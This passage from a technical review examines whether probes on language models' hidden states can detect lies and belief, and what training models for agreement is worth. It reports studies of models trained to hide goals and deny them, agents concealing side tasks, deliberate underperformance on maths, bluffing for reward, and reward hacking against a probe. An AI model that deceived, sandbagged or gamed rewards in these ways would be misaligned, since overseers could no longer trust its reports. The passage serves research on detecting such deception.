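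They found the same pattern without any training. Among five smaller models, Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model's correctness. Its judgements of Mistral 7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral's own. Asking a stronger model whether an answer is right is therefore likely to help a user more than asking the model that wrote it.

Research on how well models predict or explain their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, gives conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, when trained to predict their own behaviour, each predicted it no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of this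 advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

Xiao and colleagues scored complete test sets, where agreement between models can hide a small private signal about correctness, so their result doesn't rule out such a signal in the text. A fairer test would score the same "yes" probabilities only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the text can express only what Ashuach and colleagues' probes detected on such questions, it would score modestly even if it expressed all of that signal.

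## Whether disagreement is evidence of dishonesty

When a model writes a claim that a classifier on its hidden states rates as false, the disagreement alone doesn't show that the model lied, because the classifier's output isn't necessarily what the model believes. To show that it lied, researchers must establish that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote.

### What lying requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. Someone who thinks a bank closes at four and says it closes at five is lying, even if the bank does close at five. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong time is only mistaken.

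Philosophers disagree about the last condition. *Lying and Deception* notes that several have argued that a lie needs no intention to deceive. Some researchers who test language models also leave the intention out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes are false, whatever its purpose in making them.

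Dropping the intention widens the definition to include a model that writes a villain's lines because a user asked for them. The definition still leaves out deception that involves no false statement. For example, a car seller asked about past accidents might truthfully reply, "I've driven it every day for a year." Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that mislead without being false. A classifier for false statements isn't designed to catch these.

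### When a classifier's output counts as a belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether truth probes detect anything like belief. They trained the kind of probe that Servedio and colleagues later re-examined, using LLaMA 30B and simple statements about animals, cities and other subjects. On scientific facts, which were left out of the training data, the probe was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer.

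Then they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. If a probe rates both a statement and its negation as true, its output can't be what the model believes about that statement.

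The probe had probably learned a property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann list others, including "true and easily verified online" and "commonly believed". More varied data can rule some of these out. But researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths tend to be widely accepted and easy to look up, so some rival properties will always remain.

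Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, gives a probe pairs of statements that contradict each other. If the probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities sum to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. A probe can make the whole loss zero by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually did roughly this, and were right only 50% to 57% of the time.

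Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster gets every price movement right by reversing the uncle's predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may turn information in the hidden state into a correct answer that doesn't affect the text the model generates.

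*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something in a model's hidden states a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it stays consistent when someone negates, combines or rephrases statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
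- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Testing use requires changing the hidden state and watching the output. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that a probe has found, there are two common interventions on a hidden state $h$:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes the state's component along the direction, and steering adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of the direction to the state. Suppose a last-layer state has three numbers, $(2, 1, 5)$, and the language-model head gives the third no weight. A probe could still predict the truth perfectly from that third number, but ablating it would leave every token probability unchanged.

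In a simple test, researchers ask the model whether Paris is in France, shift its internal state along the direction, and check whether its answer gets worse. A direction that controlled only the words "true" and "false" would pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending an umbrella, even though nobody has asked it whether anything is true.

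Such tests are hard to interpret when a model might be dishonest. An accurate belief about umbrellas is useful whether a model's goal is to keep someone dry or to get them wet, so the same change in that belief could have opposite effects on the quality of the model's advice, depending on its goal. Researchers therefore need some idea of the goal before they can predict how changing a belief should affect the advice.

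*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four requirements to linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. This is better evidence for belief than the 2023 results, but steering shows only that a direction can affect the output. Ablation tests more directly whether the model normally relies on that direction. Steering and ablation can give different results, as they did in Ding and Zhang's experiment on cause and effect.

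### Four causes of the same contradiction

Suppose a model writes that the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, and a probe on its hidden states gives this claim a 5% chance of being true. The model has written something it believes to be false if the probe's number reflects a belief, but the same two outputs can arise in four ways.

The disagreement may come from an error in the classifier. The classifier may have reacted to the sentence's form or unfamiliarity, in which case a low score is weak evidence of what the model believes, even when the claim is false. Testing the classifier on negated, reworded and equally unfamiliar statements can reveal this error.

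The second is an error in the text. The model that answered "YES" to every logic question wasn't concealing anything, because a badly placed threshold was enough to produce its wrong answers. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. Models were given a multiple-choice question with one option starred, after examples in which the starred option was always correct. They often chose a wrong starred answer and then justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. The explanation is false, but if the computation that writes it has no access to the reason for the choice, the model is making up a plausible reason without knowing the real one.

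Liu and colleagues' "deception" category, which depends only on the two probabilities, can't separate such errors from role-play or from an attempt to mislead.

#### Role-play and instructions

A model may also write the false claim because someone told it to play a conspiracy theorist. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test from 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 questions for each persona, both in the role and as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions that every model got right as an assistant and wrong in the role.

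They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this comparison by recognising the persona, because only the false answers follow a persona prompt. So they also scored both answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, they checked whether the probe favoured true answers or obedient ones. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

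The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
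| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes come from earlier research. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test, so they apparently used instruction-following as a cue for honesty. This is understandable, since models are trained to be both honest and obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its score of 0.976 on the persona answers is more informative than its perfect score on the obedience test. They expect other confounding cues to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on persona answers that shared a prompt.

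The successful probe shows that a model playing a flat-earther can still represent which answers are true. Whether the model is lying depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues identify lies by comparing the model's answers with those it gives as an ordinary assistant, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. On the traditional definition, the model isn't lying to a user who asked for the character.

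*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that some prompts seem to change what the model believes. In that case the model's statement would be sincere, even though it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found during long conversations could be an example.

#### Strategic deception

The remaining cause, strategic deception, is the one that worries safety researchers most. Smith and colleagues define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They contrast it with simpler behaviour that also misleads. A stick insect fools predators by looking like a twig. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic deception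 because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent think.

Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and its hidden states may still represent the right answers. But Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably carrying out a learned response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

One suggested way to tell conditioned behaviour from strategic deception is to vary the situation. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, its behaviour is probably conditioned. Similarly, researchers can change what a model has been told about the user's knowledge or the consequences of an answer. A strategic deceiver should change its behaviour when the deception would no longer work. A probe's score on a single answer does not compare behaviour across situations.

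### Probes trained to detect deception

Some researchers train probes on deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then made it state the same fact in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. It used none of the last five tokens of each statement, so it couldn't rely on whether the fact was true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this method.

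The researchers tested the probe on situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Liars' Bench, a set of tests that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers more kinds of lie, including some that models tell because of their training. In one part of it, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if researchers instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule establishes that the model can produce the right answer, but not whether it had a motive of its own. According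 to Cooney and colleagues, the detectors Kretschmar and colleagues tested did little better than chance in many of the settings.

Natarajan and colleagues used ten datasets from these and other sources to find out why. On Gemma 2 9B, the 2025 method had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game where the model was prompted to lie, but 0.374 on a set of known facts that the model denied under pressure.

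They then trained new probes with different pairs of instructions. Some pairs targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment, while others varied only the wording used to describe honesty and dishonesty. The best single probe raised the average to only 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On the known facts, for example, a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same test. However, further experiments with synthetic data suggest that knowing the type of deception in advance helps.

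Separate probes, each trained on one dataset's own examples, reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These kinds of deception are therefore easy to detect with a probe trained on examples of them, although some of the probes may have learned cues specific to one dataset. The 2025 method can also raise false alarms on fiction and role-play, which suggests that it partly detects made-up content in general.

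#### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, a prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. A model trained to hide something might differ internally. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. One set treats the user as female but denies having any idea of the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the model held the belief. They kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning showed it. The detectors didn't read that reasoning, except in one case. The researchers also asked for translations into French, where the speaker's gender changes the grammar, to see whether the model would use a feminine form without being asked about gender. The better of their two base models relied on the trained belief in 78% of such tests.

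They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
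| Token probabilities of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the failure comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. On trained lies, the 2025 probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but too few lies crossed the threshold for it to do much better than guessing. A different threshold would help, but someone looking for an unknown lie has no labelled examples to set it with.

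A language model that read the transcript, including the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Comparing this result with a probe's favours the language model, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. It still shows that a probe isn't always the best detector when a model's reasoning reveals the lie.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that text can be a strong baseline. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it was only between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Qwen3 235B reached between 0.98 and 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. The labels were hard to get right, and about a quarter changed when a second model reviewed the candidate lies with full information.

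### Identical denials

The strongest argument for reading hidden states is that two models can write the same sentence when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors for this situation on the largest collection of examples so far, 163,016 conversations. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. In nearly all of them, the conversation itself shows whether the reply is false, for instance because a tool returned a result that the model then misreported.

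For other cases, they accept two further kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The model may give a different answer once they remove a pressure or incentive, or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

The researchers first tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores after "Yes" and after "No". The comparison detectors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

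On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text reader. On another, the best probe had 0.980 and the best text reader 0.976. These gaps are small, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor has to work at a low false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text reader based on Kimi K3. Because the agents were following instructions, the result is about detecting concealed actions and doesn't show that a model had formed a plan to deceive.

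In the hidden-goal tests, which come closer to the core problem, two models deny having the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the reasoning removed, a reader can't tell from the transcripts which denials are lies. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The probe's AUROC varied across the eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. It was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a score based on the model's output. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the admitting and denying replies. This score's median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the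 probe's 0.908. Even when a model denies lying, its output can therefore still contain evidence of the lie for someone who asks a further question and can see the token probabilities.

The mathematics result shows how hard it is to judge a probe when nobody can observe the belief directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies it, and that the probe is therefore working correctly. They report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. But in Cooney and colleagues' tests, models of this type mentioned the behaviour in their reasoning on 94% of new mathematics questions, so they do represent it in some situations. Researchers who explain a probe's failures by saying the belief was absent need evidence of this that doesn't come from the probe. Cooney and colleagues point out that getting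 such evidence is somewhat circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models themselves, and its results make the question even less clear. The model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but treats users of a free version normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2%. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users might be said to "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the same weights can produce a denial that is a lie when given to business customers but sincere when given to free users.

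### What an alarm is worth

A detector can catch most lies and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, or about 8%, are lies.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are lies, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

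$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a benchmark where half the answers are lies, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were a lie, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. At that same rate of lying, 7% of the 2025 probe's alarms would be correct, based on its corrected figures of 73.2% detection at 1% false alarms. The probe that separated the identical denials had 94% detection at 3% false alarms, so 3% of its alarms would be correct.

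In the example, an alarm still raises the chance of a lie from 0.1% to 8%, and someone who examined only the 1,089 flagged answers would find 90 of the 100 lies. Cooney and colleagues use the term "weak hope" for the idea that lie detectors can help investigators decide where to look in this way. The "strong hope" is that a detector could justify a claim such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. In June 2026 they concluded that the strong hope was well out of reach. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained better probes later that year, but they too warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

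The false-alarm rate also depends on what people ask for. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 answers are fiction, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those. That adds about 1,000 alarms and roughly halves the share of alarms that are lies. Running the same probe again wouldn't remove them, because it would flag the same fiction again. Asking the model the same question without the story would be a better check, since it could show whether the model asserts the false claim when it isn't asked to invent anything.

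## What agreement is worth after training for it

When a classifier and a model's text disagree, developers can train them to agree. Users then see one consistent answer, but the agreement may be weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be without that training.

Suppose two readouts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If a developer trains one readout to copy the other exactly, the two agree on every question, but their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

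Real training usually falls between these extremes. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of agreed answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.64 + 0.16\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

which is 86% when $\rho$ is 0.5. Copying also removes a warning. With independent errors, each readout is wrong on 20% of questions, and the other contradicts it on four-fifths of those. After copying, disagreement exposes none of the mistakes.

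Training for agreement can still be worthwhile if it also makes the answers more accurate. If both readouts improved to 90% accuracy and always agreed, their agreement would add no evidence, but users would get more right answers. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether the training includes information about which answers are correct. Choosing a checkpoint partly by agreement, as CLSGen did, can also favour shared errors, though more weakly than training for agreement does.

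### Training two judgements inside one model

Some models produce their own training data by writing several responses to a prompt, judging which is better, and learning from that judgement. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two judgements from such a model, a version of Mistral 7B. The first was the model's verdict when prompted to judge, and the second was inferred from its token probabilities. Training on preferences makes preferred responses more likely, so the response whose probability has risen more relative to a reference model counts as the preferred one.

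The two judgements conflicted on 48% to 52% of pairs. One weak judge is enough to explain this, because a judge that guesses will disagree with any unrelated judge on about half of all pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, the model's verdicts were right only about half the time, about as good as guessing.

Zhou and colleagues added a loss that pulls the judgements together. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the two judgements assign to the two responses. The loss is

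$$\mathbb{1}[P \text{ confident}]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + H(P)\big)$$

A judgement is confident if it gives one response a probability above 70%. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two judgements are, and training changes only its first argument, so a confident judgement acts as a fixed target for the other. The entropy $H$ is highest at 50–50, so the entropy term stops the judgements from agreeing by both becoming undecided.

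This loss doesn't depend on which response is actually better. If one judgement gives the worse response 80% and the other gives it 45%, the loss pulls the second judgement towards the mistake. As a further safeguard, Zhou and colleagues trained the model's responses only on pairs where the two judgements agreed.

After three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. Removing the agreement loss from the third round gave 22.7%, so the loss contributed about 2 points in that round. Its earlier contribution is unknown because the first two rounds still used it in this test. Accuracy stayed at about 60% on exam questions and 36% on school maths. The training therefore improved the responses, as judged by the GPT-4 model that compared them, but didn't make the model more knowledgeable.

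Even after training for agreement, the two judgements were more accurate on RewardBench when they agreed than either was alone. For a second model, an instruction-tuned Mistral, accuracy on agreed pairs rose from round to round with agreement training and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. So agreement can still be a useful sign of accuracy after a model is trained for it. The comparison between methods is rough because Zhou and colleagues left out pairs without a valid verdict, and the pairs left out differed between methods.

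Researchers have also trained models to make their answers agree with their own checks of those answers. A model can be consistent while both its answer and its check are wrong, so *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reports the accuracy of each. Training on consistent examples, without labelled data, improved both accuracies on several tasks.

Full agreement isn't always the right goal, either. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good check should accept both, but a model asked for an example needn't write them equally often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, therefore corrected each answer's probability for how common the answer is before training the model to rank answers as its check does. They also used labels, where available, to discard pairs that would teach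 the model to prefer a wrong answer. After this training, the corrected probabilities separated right from wrong answers up to 7.3 AUROC points better than they did after the best earlier method, and the check got no worse.

Training for agreement without labels can be harmful. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) redrew charts in different styles, asked image-reading models the same questions about each version, and used the most common answer as a training target. Accuracy fell in all five runs.

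Their explanation is that agreement is good evidence only if a model's wrong answers vary. Suppose a model's mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong answers. Each can have at most a third of the total probability, so an answer with more than a third must be right. If all the mistakes fall on one wrong answer, even a nearly unanimous answer can be wrong. Training on the most common answer concentrates mistakes in this way. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise notes that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse.

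### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Training can also target a model's stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched its consistency across samples. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence from the number that were correct, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Because the targets depended on correctness, they required an answer key and could differ from consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is consistent but gets a target of 5%.

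Cacioli registered the procedure and its success criteria in advance. The procedure kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. The experiment failed, with the AUROC of stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and the share of correct answers falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

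He then put all 2,000 questions back, a change he had not registered. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on token probabilities. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the format.

This success was partial. The model wrote either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time, so both were off by about 18 points. A probe on the original model had ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points, the same drop as in the filtered version, so training on wrong answers is probably not the main cause. Cacioli used one model and one random seed, and describes the second result as exploratory.

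His follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), used a probe's scores as the targets instead. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one readout to copy another, using Qwen3 14B. They trained a probe on the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer, and replaced the confidence in the model's own responses with the probe's score. Then they fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. For example, the model had named York as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, when the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training example became "York, 66".

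On three question sets not used in training, calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. This helps anyone who can read only the model's text. But a developer who later finds that the probe and the stated confidence agree learns little about the answer, because the training made one follow the other. The same is true of Miao and Ungar's steering, which made a model write the probe's estimate.

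The trained confidence also repeats the mistakes of the signal it was trained on. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every ordering of the options, the probe's average estimate was still 67%, and the trained confidence was high too. Another version was trained on how often each answer recurred among the model's samples. On 13% of questions, that frequency was 38 points too low on average, and the model trained on it repeated the error.

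Developers can avoid copying by training stated confidence directly on outcomes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that states confidence $p$ earns $2p - p^2$ if its answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. At a true chance of 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 95% earns 0.43. *Rewarding Doubt* describes the same approach with a logarithmic reward. If a probe agrees with confidence trained this way, the agreement can't come from copying, though the two may still share errors.

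### Using a probe as a reward

Training can also reward a model for responses that a probe rates highly. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, compared this with milder uses of the same probe. The model, a Qwen2.5 with only 0.5 billion parameters, had to combine given numbers into an equation that gave a target result. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the model's equation was correct.

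| Use of the probe | Compared with | Accuracy without the probe | Accuracy with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 finished responses | A single response | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Sole reward | The model before this training | 57.2% | 32.1% |
| Reward multiplied by an exact checker's score | Training with the checker alone | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing 4 of every 8 responses to learn from | Training with the checker alone | 58.3% | 59.8% |

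Optimizing a model against a classifier can make the classifier less informative. When the probe's score was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe's average score rose to 0.99. Before this training, correct solutions more often contained phrases such as "step by step" or "verified", and the probe had learned partly from such stylistic features. In a second run that started from an earlier version of the model, every response came to contain at least three of these features, whether the equation was right or wrong.

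The two milder ways of using the probe in training kept the exact checker, which gave a wrong equation at most a tenth of the full reward. The small gains from these methods were not statistically significant when the students counted one response per problem. The students also proposed using the probe's scores only to reduce random variation in the training signal, but didn't test this. They tested the probe as a reward on only one small model and one task, so the size of the loss may differ for other models.

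A classifier can be part of the reward without causing this collapse if the reward also depends on whether the answer is correct. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model of the same size to read each response and estimate the probability $s$ that it was correct. They added $-(s-z)^2$ to the first model's reward, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Making a wrong answer look convincing therefore lowers the reward. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at $s = 0.9$ but only 0.01 at $s = 0.1$.

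They also retrained the estimator on new responses between rounds. On HotpotQA questions, the estimator's AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.800, and the first model's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.3%. Training both models at once gave a lower AUROC, 0.773, and a lower accuracy, 60.5%.

A probe kept out of training can preserve evidence that the text has lost. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a model logic problems and a reward that could favour bluffing. Suppose the answer "derivable" always scores at least 0.9, even without a proof, while "underivable" scores 1 only if the model supports it with a valid list of everything that does follow. A model whose lists are valid 77% of the time gets more reward by always answering "derivable". When training made the model bluff like this, a linear probe fitted beforehand could still read the right answer from the model's hidden states.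 Training the text and the probe to agree might have removed that signal.

### What to measure

A high agreement rate alone doesn't show whether training led to real improvement or only to copying. The table shows invented results for 1,000 yes-or-no questions that were not used in training. Models A and B are two possible outcomes of training the same original model for agreement.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
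|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Text accuracy | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Agreement | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy where they agree | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| Classifier's accuracy where they disagree | 60% | 75% | 50% |

Both trained models reach 96% agreement. Training mostly taught model A to copy the classifier's answer in its generated text. The classifier still makes 200 mistakes, but the generated text now disagrees with only 10 of them, compared with 80 before training. In model B, both outputs have improved, and agreement is better evidence that they are correct than it was before training.

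Developers should therefore report each output's accuracy on held-out data, how often the two outputs agree, and each output's accuracy on the questions where they disagree. Measuring the last figure accurately requires a large test set. At 96% agreement, 1,000 questions include only 40 disagreements, so the margin of error on model A's 75% is about 13 points. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports this kind of figure for two ways of voting among a model's sampled answers. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the same answer as a plain majority in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of the rest.

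Developers should also test a newly fitted probe alongside the old one, because even training that doesn't involve the old probe can make it outdated. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on coding tasks, while the score for probes refitted during training fell only to 0.792. About half of the old probe's decline therefore came from its poor fit to the new hidden states.
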